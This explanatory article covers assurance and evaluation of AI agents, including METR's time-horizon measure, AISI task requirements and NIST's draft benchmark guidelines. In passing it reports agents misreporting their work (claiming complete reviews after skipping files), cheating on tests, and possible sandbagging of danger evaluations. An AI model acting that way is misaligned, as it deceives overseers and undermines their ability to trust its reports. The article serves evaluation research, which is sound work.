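# Assurance standards for AI agents: measuring what agents can do and what they might risk

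## What an assurance standard is, and why agents are hard to test

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, research questions on the web and operate office programs. An assurance standard for agents would specify how to test them, what the testers must report, and what other people may conclude from the results. No single standard does all of that yet, but parts of one exist separately as test protocols (written procedures for running an evaluation), advice on benchmarks, certificates for business use, and laws that require some form of checking.

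Researchers have no standard definition of "agent" either, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A fixed workflow that calls a model at one point could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so two published results about "agents" may concern very different systems.

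### An agent that issues refunds

A small firm might hand its accounts inbox to an agent. Each morning the agent reads the new invoices, matches them against bank payments, and refunds customers who have paid twice. The language model at the centre of the agent only produces text. The agent does everything else through tools, which are functions it can call to fetch information or change something. This agent's tools are a search of the bank records, a customer lookup, a refund command and an email command. The software around the model is called the scaffold (or "harness" in some sources). It gives the model its instructions and list of tools, runs the calls the model writes, returns the results, and keeps notes on long jobs. The transcript is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and result.

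The end of an agent's transcript can differ from what actually happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for a refund agent much like the one above. One automatic check confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. Another searches the transcript for three calls, one to verify the customer's identity, one to pay a refund of no more than 100, and one to send a confirmation. The agent has ten turns. A second language model then grades the tone of the replies and whether they are based on the firm's refund policy.

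### Four separate questions

Suppose the agent passes such a test with 92 out of 100 customers. The firm's owner could treat that figure as the answer to any of four questions, but it is a decent answer to at most one of them.

Capability is what an agent can do when it is well set up and tries. A clumsy set-up makes a strong agent look weak, so measuring capability requires elicitation, which is the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out an agent's full ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent finishes with a given probability. Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has a choice. The refund agent can pay out without checking anyone's identity. A test in which every customer is polite and every identity check works will not show whether it does so when the customer is furious and the check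 keeps failing.

Reliability is how steadily and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its failures are. Researchers at Princeton have developed a set of metrics for it. Being able to do a task is different from doing it every time. Anthropic's guide calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Harm depends heavily on things outside the agent. Eight failures in 100 are a nuisance if the refund command is capped at a small sum and an accountant reads the day's list, but they could bankrupt the firm if neither safeguard is in place.

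*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability and safety need separate measures because an agent can do well on one by doing badly on the other. An agent that stops whenever something looks odd, for example, prevents financial losses but leaves the work undone. The paper also distinguishes safety failures from small errors within a task, such as a malformed tool call that the agent then corrects. An unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even if the final answer is right.

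### From a test to a claim

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British public bodies, describes a process in which testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance gives confidence in the system. The process ends with a claim that others, such as customers or insurers, can rely on without repeating the test.

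The usual mistake is to claim more than the test showed. Suppose a firm runs its agent 500 times on copies of last year's invoices, and the agent never pays a refund without checking identity. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n, here 0.6%, so the firm can't conclude that the agent always checks. If it pays 10,000 refunds a month, about 60 could still go unchecked. The bound also applies only to the model and scaffold tested, and to invoices like last year's. It no longer holds once the vendor updates the model, an engineer adds a tool, or a fraudster starts writing invoices to fool the agent.

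Evidence must also come from a source other than the agent's own account. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Smyth and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

### Who writes the standards

People use the word "standard" for documents that differ widely in how binding they are. The least binding are voluntary guidelines, which government agencies, companies and research groups write. The British framework is one example, and describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, does much of this work.

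An auditable standard consists of requirements that an outsider can check one at a time, such as a rule that the firm must keep a log of every payment its agent makes. Most standards are written by committees at bodies such as ISO and IEC internationally and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, though private groups write some. The committees' members come from industry, government and universities. Meeting a standard doesn't necessarily show that an agent works well. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, so a firm could meet all of them and still run an agent that issues refunds carelessly.

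In certification, a certification body audits a firm or product against an auditable standard and issues a certificate. The audited firm normally pays, which is one reason accreditation bodies exist to check the auditors. Conformity assessment is a wider term that also covers a maker checking its own product. When standards have legal backing, legislators state in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. In the European Union, a maker that follows a standard the European Commission has accepted for this purpose is legally presumed to have met the matching requirements.

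Engineers also use "standard" for technical protocols such as MCP and A2A, which define how agents exchange messages with tools or with each other.

US federal agencies have begun to write "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", following the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch, and that the White House's reason is that the new term better captures what the technology can do. The order defines SI by pointing to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, so the legal meaning is unchanged. "SI" in a title therefore doesn't imply superhuman ability, although the industry generally uses "superintelligence"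 for a hypothetical intellect beyond the human.

The terms "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" will both be in use for a while. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department is leaving legal language and historical records unchanged, while NIST's 2017 overview of its AI work is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST's centre for AI standards, formerly CAISI, is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

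### What changes over many steps

Testing a model on single questions is fairly simple because each answer can be graded on its own. Agents are harder to test because each action depends on the ones before it. If a task takes N steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the chance of completing the task is p^N. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99^100), while an agent with a 99.9% rate has about a 90% chance. The first agent's chance falls below 50% at 69 steps and the second's at 693, yet a test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between them.

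Real steps are not independent, which can make an error-free run more or less likely than if they were. Suppose one batch of invoices in ten is in a format the agent handles badly. The agent has a 10% chance of error at every step on that batch and makes no errors on the other nine. Average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about 90% of batches now get through 100 steps without an error, because the errors are concentrated in the same few batches.

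Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted one set of research-engineering tasks well, which would give every agent a half-life. Ord has since revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the failure rate probably falls as the task proceeds, so agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. A mixture of easy and awkward batches would produce this pattern, because runs on awkward batches fail early and most of those still going at step 50 are on easy ones.

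An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong results into the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell. They also read through failed runs by hand and judged that a similar effect was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging whether a single step is correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

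But agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which can matter more than a low error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about six in ten are. The numbers are invented, but the model shows why two agents with the same error rate can have very different records.

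It is less clear how often real agents recover from errors. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the transcripts contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They studied only failed runs, so they missed any that an agent rescued, and they used a language model to annotate the transcripts. Still, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, similarly reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without an outside signal, and sometimes make it worse. A refund agent is more likely to recover from an error if it compares its figures with the bank's than if it rereads its own notes.

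With enough checking, a long chain of steps can finish without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo, Dailey and colleagues (2025) split a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps and had several model calls vote on each one. Every correct move in that puzzle follows from a known rule, but accounting work can seldom be divided so neatly.

The agent's actions also change the environment it works in. If the refund agent sends a payment and the bank's confirmation never arrives, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the bank discard a second copy. In another benchmark, LIMBO, such keys cut duplicates from 28%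 to 4%. They work less well when the software derives the key from the wording of the request, because the model may word the retry differently, which changes the key. Each trial also needs a fresh copy of the bank records, or the second trial will start with the changes the first one made.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how much is at stake. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The problem came entirely from the renaming and the message, the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

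Grading is harder as well, because several routes can lead to the same result. In one example from Anthropic's guide, the company's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A grader that accepts only one route will mark such runs wrong. But checking only the end state can let bad runs pass, since an agent can make the books balance by deleting an invoice.

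Testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together, and another engineering post by Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects long coding jobs. Sometimes the scaffold produces the answer by itself. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs in one public collection. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs. A score reported without a description of the scaffold is therefore hard to interpret and harder to reproduce.

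Lastly, the test itself can do damage. Testers must give an agent a refund command to see what it does with it, and if the command reaches a live account, a failed trial costs real money. Testers commonly run the agent on an isolated machine and replace outside services with imitations, but both precautions limit what they can observe. In 92 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system, so those transcripts give almost no evidence about harm to third parties.

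## METR's evaluation protocol and the length of task an agent can finish

In March 2024 METR published a collection of resources for testing whether AI models could do dangerous things without human help. It contained a suite of tasks, software for running them, guidelines on elicitation and an example test protocol. METR called the collection version 0.1 and warned of "many bugs, mistakes, and problems", but released it because few other proposals existed that a tester could run. METR now computes its scores differently, but the old protocol is still a good introduction to how capability testing works.

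### The example protocol of 2024

A tester begins with a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. METR's threat model is autonomous systems that can carry out a harmful task from start to finish without a person as the bottleneck. Such a system need not have escaped human control or have aims of its own. For example, a criminal could steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and set the model to work on fraud. METR left out models that are dangerous mainly for the advice they give, such as how to make a pathogen, and recommended separate tests for those.

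The tester then picks tasks of graded difficulty. METR sorted its own into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and level 6 tasks take 64 to 256 hours. Building a phishing site with a plausible domain and login page is a level 3 task, at one to four hours. Level 5, at 16 to 64 hours, includes a harder version of the refund agent's job: finding possible duplicate transactions in payment data while getting historical exchange rates and time zones right. The tasks were only loosely linked to the threat, and METR acknowledged that the suite measured something closer to general professional skill in engineering and research than the steps of any particular crime.

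The team first does its elicitation, which can include fine-tuning the model (training it a little further), on a development set of tasks reserved for practice. It doesn't use the test tasks for this, because tuning the agent on them could raise the score without raising the underlying ability. Each test run then gets a computing budget worth at least twice the human labour that the task would take. Results vary a lot between runs even when the set-up is identical, so a team that wants to claim a score below some danger threshold must keep running the tests until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for choosing when to stop. Otherwise, the team must treat the model as above the threshold.

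A reviewer next reads the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks and decides whether the failure was real or spurious. A real failure shows a limit of the agent. A spurious one comes from a fault that a competent user would soon fix, such as a broken tool, an ambiguous instruction or a crashed server, and the team corrects that fault. This review takes a lot of labour. METR noted that a team will overestimate the model if it wrongly treats failures as spurious, and underestimate it if it overlooks fixable faults.

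To compute the score, the tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total, L. The score in hours is H = 4^L/60. Suppose an agent's averages are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Then L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. An agent with averages of 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a higher score, 2.8 hours, but METR treated that pattern as a warning sign. An agent that fails 30% of jobs lasting a few minutes should not be finishing a fifth of jobs lasting a month, so something is probably wrong with the tasks or the set-up.

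Finally, the tester adds a safety margin, because people often get more out of a model after its release than the testers did before. METR published a short research report with very approximate estimates of how large the margin should be. The tasks might have suited the best agents of the time too well, which would exaggerate the effect of later improvements. But people with access to a model's weights could probably improve it much more than METR had.

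The tester compares the adjusted score with thresholds for storing, using, releasing or scaling up the model. METR felt able to defend only one threshold, a score of one hour, which it described as very conservative. Below that, it thought none of those steps was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. This reasoning infers low risk from low capability, so it doesn't apply to more capable models. In 2025, leading models passed one hour on METR's later measure. That measure is calculated differently, but few people would now expect a leading model to score below the old threshold.

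### Why a test for danger seeks the most an agent can do

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone else could get it to do with better prompts, tools or training. A firm choosing an agent for its accounts inbox can mostly ignore the gap, since it will use the agent as configured. A test for danger has to support the conclusion that the model cannot do some harmful thing, and one person with a better set-up can prove that conclusion wrong. Attackers can also retry as often as their budget allows and keep the best attempt.

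No amount of effort is certain to close the gap. The 2024 protocol's criterion was whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If a developer's own team makes little progress in a month, that is moderately good evidence that outsiders would need a large effort to do better. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general advances in scaffolds may make it easy to do better next year.

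Developers also have an interest in low scores on tests for danger. In 2024 they could get low scores with little effort, even without knowing the test tasks, because models trained as chat assistants did badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone improved the set-up. METR suggested that outside evaluators do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report of it. The weakest option was for the developer to state publicly that it had tried its best, with whistleblowers as the safeguard.

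Some developers have since made commitments about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such commitments, quotes one that ties elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers in each threat model. The commitment mentions fine-tuning, teams of several agents, prompt optimisation and whatever tools help most. The reviewers gave it 75% on this point and asked for specifics, such as how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether a developer has kept its commitment.

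Switching between two competent scaffolds seems to matter less than one might expect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes moving the organisation's tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in success rates, and on a larger set of tasks o3's two results were nearly equal. However, METR had put effort into both set-ups, so the comparison gives no estimate of how much more a determined attacker could get from a model than a careless tester would.

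### What AISI requires of a single task

A protocol like METR's depends on the quality of the tasks in it. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what an outside author must do before AISI will accept a new evaluation into its suite for autonomous systems. The document is undated, but it uses the institute's earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The author must:

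- build the evaluation in Inspect;
- follow AISI's template for the code, pass its automatic checks, and supply a description, maintenance notes and structured metadata;
- include a "canary string" in the description, a unique code that helps AISI detect whether the files have ended up in a model's training data;
- make scoring fully automatic;
- supply a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one example, and one for each category if the evaluation has several;
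- run the evaluation on a leading model and read the logs for connection errors, tool faults and anything else that could make models underperform;
- write tests for any custom tools and scorers, and for any outside data that the task fetches;
- avoid encouraging the agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, if necessary by simulating the danger or testing a harmless part of it.

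A longer list of recommendations follows. AISI will accept an evaluation that ignores them, but it advises authors to:

- use pass or fail as the main score, with more detailed scores alongside it;
- let a language model compare an answer with the correct one, but not hand out marks, because such marks have known problems of accuracy and bias;
- use Inspect's basic agent unless a custom one would do materially better;
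- fix the versions of all software, keep extra software to a minimum, and avoid set-up by hand;
- test the whole evaluation from end to end, ideally with simulated model replies;
- make the agent's decisions and actions easy to see in the logs;
- choose tasks that are possible but hard enough to last 12 to 24 months before models master them;
- replace websites and other changeable resources with fixed copies, so that scores stay comparable over time;
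- measure one capability at a time, without obstacles such as an overly strict answer format;
- split long tasks into subtasks, and keep one version that runs the whole way through;
- ask an expert how they would do the task.

The required list is mostly good software practice, and several of the recommendations matter more to whether a score is meaningful. An author who never consults an expert may not know that professionals have a tool that makes a hard task easy, and AISI warns that this can lead authors to severely underestimate the agent. Requiring somebody to complete one example rules out impossible tasks, but not tasks that an agent can pass by cheating. The list also doesn't require authors to time anyone doing the work, though METR's measure depends on those times.

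### From human times to a time horizon

METR introduced the current form of its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It argued that the length of a task should be a good predictor of whether agents can finish it, because they tend to fail more on long chains of steps than on single steps. On METR's tasks, the time experts needed strongly predicted whether models succeeded.

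To get those times, METR hires people with about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. When METR has no usable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that usable times were missing for 29% of tasks.

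To test an agent, METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each test task. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and the reviewers rescore runs where necessary. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough computing budget. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

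p = s(b(log2 h − log2 t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and s(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software estimates h and b by searching for the values that make the agent's observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

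Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours and a slope of b = 1. For a one-hour task, log2 4 − log2 1 = 2, and s(2) is 0.88, so the predicted success rate is 88%. For a 16-hour task it is s(−2), or 12%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which s equals 0.8, so the bracket must equal ln 4, about 1.39. Then log2 t = 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, and t is about 1.5 hours. With the same h but a shallower slope of b = 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 35 minutes. Two agents with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a lot in the length of task people would trust them with.

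A firm that lets an agent pay refunds would care more about a 99% horizon, which is about ten minutes in the first example. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

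An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results between runs on the rest. A user who knew which third a job belonged to would learn far more from that than from the horizon.

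### The task suite and the trend

The version of the suite METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. METR (2026) counts 66 very short tasks, 157 from HCAST (software, machine-learning and security tasks) and five from RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems). The tasks take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. About 15% are public.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of the original paper, reports that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and puts o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. There were already signs that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024. After enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old suite.

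Part of that difference came from the new tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the line. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A standard that used horizons as thresholds would have to keep the same task suite, or re-measure older models whenever the suite changed.

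| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last row is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this prediction much too conservative.

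METR published newer results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error bars for either figure.

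### Whether the longest tasks can separate the best models

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly samples task families, tasks and attempts from its own data, with replacement, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the estimate varies. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model finished most of METR's tasks. Its upper limit is 66 hours, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so that end of the interval depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

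One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. GPT-5's interval overlaps with that of Opus 4.6, but most of the uncertainty in both comes from which tasks METR happened to include. Because both models took the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could still show that one is better. That comparison requires tasks that one model can do and the other can't, and by early 2026 few such tasks remained for the most capable models. Cotra judged it "really hard" to tell capability levels apart at that level.

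A handful of tasks can now change the result by hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. METR attributes the drop to the large influence of a small number of tasks. Training on leaked answers could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model did well on other optimisation problems too.

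The logistic curve can produce odd results. When METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, improving on its real results, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The curve approaches 100% success on very easy tasks, so an occasional failure there flattens it and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve predicted unseen results better when METR gave all models the same slope than when each had its own, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same.

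The 80% horizon is even less settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published values are off by a factor of about ten, in the opposite direction from METR's alternative curves. Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower an agent's success more than the easy ones raise it. The same analysis puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, close to METR's figure, so the dispute is mostly about the horizon's length rather than its growth rate.

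The November suite includes much longer tasks, which should help to separate the top models. But Faisal reports that most of the human completion times are estimates. METR calculated that 80% of such estimates in the older suite were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task marked as 40 hours could actually take a person 10 hours or 160. METR measured that error on tasks that people had also completed, so the estimates for week-long work could be less accurate.

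### Objections to the measure, and METR's replies

Many critics object mainly to the conclusions people draw from the measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though the tasks all come from a few technical fields. METR agrees that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and general computer use, and finds similar exponential trends at very different levels, often with weaker data than in the original study. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The similar trends support the original finding of exponential growth reasonably well, but the differences in level mean that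 METR's chart can't be used to infer a refund agent's horizon.

METR acknowledges that it has too few long tasks. In the January suite, 31 tasks had estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but only five of those estimates came from timing people. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because a skilled professional can spend days on an attempt and still fail. Work that takes weeks also usually involves colleagues and changing instructions, and leaving them out makes a task easier to score but less like the real job.

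The choice of human baseline affects every horizon and can bias it upward or downward. METR's contractors lack background knowledge, so they are slower than somebody who already knows the project. METR therefore advises readers to compare a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not an established employee. But METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are because people who give up or fail drop out of the average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 61% of attempts in HCAST succeeded, and that 110 of the benchmark's 189 tasks had at least one success.

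ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated the size of this effect. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because METR would then have underestimated the lengths of those tasks relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

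Human time would be an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI even if it were timed perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 models and compared that with its human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

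The most important objection for ordinary use is that METR's tasks have exact success criteria that a program can check, and most office work does not. METR's own studies support this objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

METR responded in November by adding tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say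 how fast models are improving at them.

Records of real work inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. Faisal reports that Naam found horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived those projections from the models' scores on a separate capabilities index, not from METR's direct measurements of the same models, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

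## NIST's draft practices for agent benchmarks, and the problem of cheating

Most published scores for agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Testers largely choose their own set-up, so two scores on the same tasks can be hard to compare. In January 2026 NIST released draft guidelines for this kind of testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The guidelines set out voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, and draw on CAISI's experience of testing leading models with US companies. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems.

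No final version of the draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March. In July, a guide from an international network for AI measurement, NAAIMES (2026), still referred readers to the draft for advice on scaffolds and other agent-specific matters. NIST's news list for the centre doesn't mention a final version either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. The centre has since begun consulting on a different kind of test, which measures the extra ability that people gain from AI. Comments on that document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), are open until 22 February 2027. A separate programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, covers how agents connect securely to other systems.

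### From an objective to a qualified claim

The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in order and mainly argues for making reliability a separate objective.

A tester first decides what the evaluation should measure. The draft focuses on capability, though it says many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. It lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments. The owner of the refund agent might want to know how many hours of work the agent saves in an average week, or how much money it could lose in its worst week. These questions need different tests. The tester then picks a benchmark that fits the objective. The owner would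 learn little about either question from a high score for fixing software bugs.

Next, the tester designs the test around four principles: comparability, external validity (whether the results carry over to real use), cost control, and getting good performance out of the system. These principles can conflict. Running every model in the same plain scaffold makes comparison simpler, but customers may never use that scaffold, and it may suit some models better than others. Running each model in its developer's own scaffold is closer to what customers buy, but the tester can't tell how much of any difference in results comes from the model. The draft also covers documenting settings, tracking results over time, and looking for common bugs.

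When reporting results, the tester gives the statistical uncertainty, shares the details of the evaluation, and considers publishing results for each task as well as the average. Releasing transcripts is another emerging practice. Any claim should include suitable qualifications. For example, a firm that tested its agent on simple invoices should say so when it quotes the score.

### The settings of an agent test

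Testing an agent involves many choices that barely arise when a model answers single questions. The main ones are:

- the scaffold, including its version and the instructions it gives the model;
- the tools, since an agent with internet access, for example, may be able to look up the answers;
- the environment, meaning the exact software the agent works in and the memory and processors available to it;
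- the budgets of time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for);
- the stopping rule, which may end a run when the agent declares the job finished, after a fixed number of steps, or when a budget runs out;
- the number of trials on each task, and the rule for combining them into a score.

The last choice alone can greatly change the score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each trial on every task, so its average score is 50%. If the tester runs five trials and counts a task as solved when at least one succeeds, the expected score is 97%. If all five must succeed, it is 3%. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

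### How far a scaffold can move a score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as setting up a web server. Each task has its own limits on time, memory and processors. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that official submissions must include five trials per task and leave those limits unchanged. Even under these rules, it found large score differences between scaffolds running the same model, well above the standard errors of most of the scores.

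In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models in two scaffolds, OpenAI's own Codex and the benchmark's simpler default, Terminus-2. GPT-5.4's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's was about 30 points higher. The paper's conference abstract gives the largest drop as 29.9 points.

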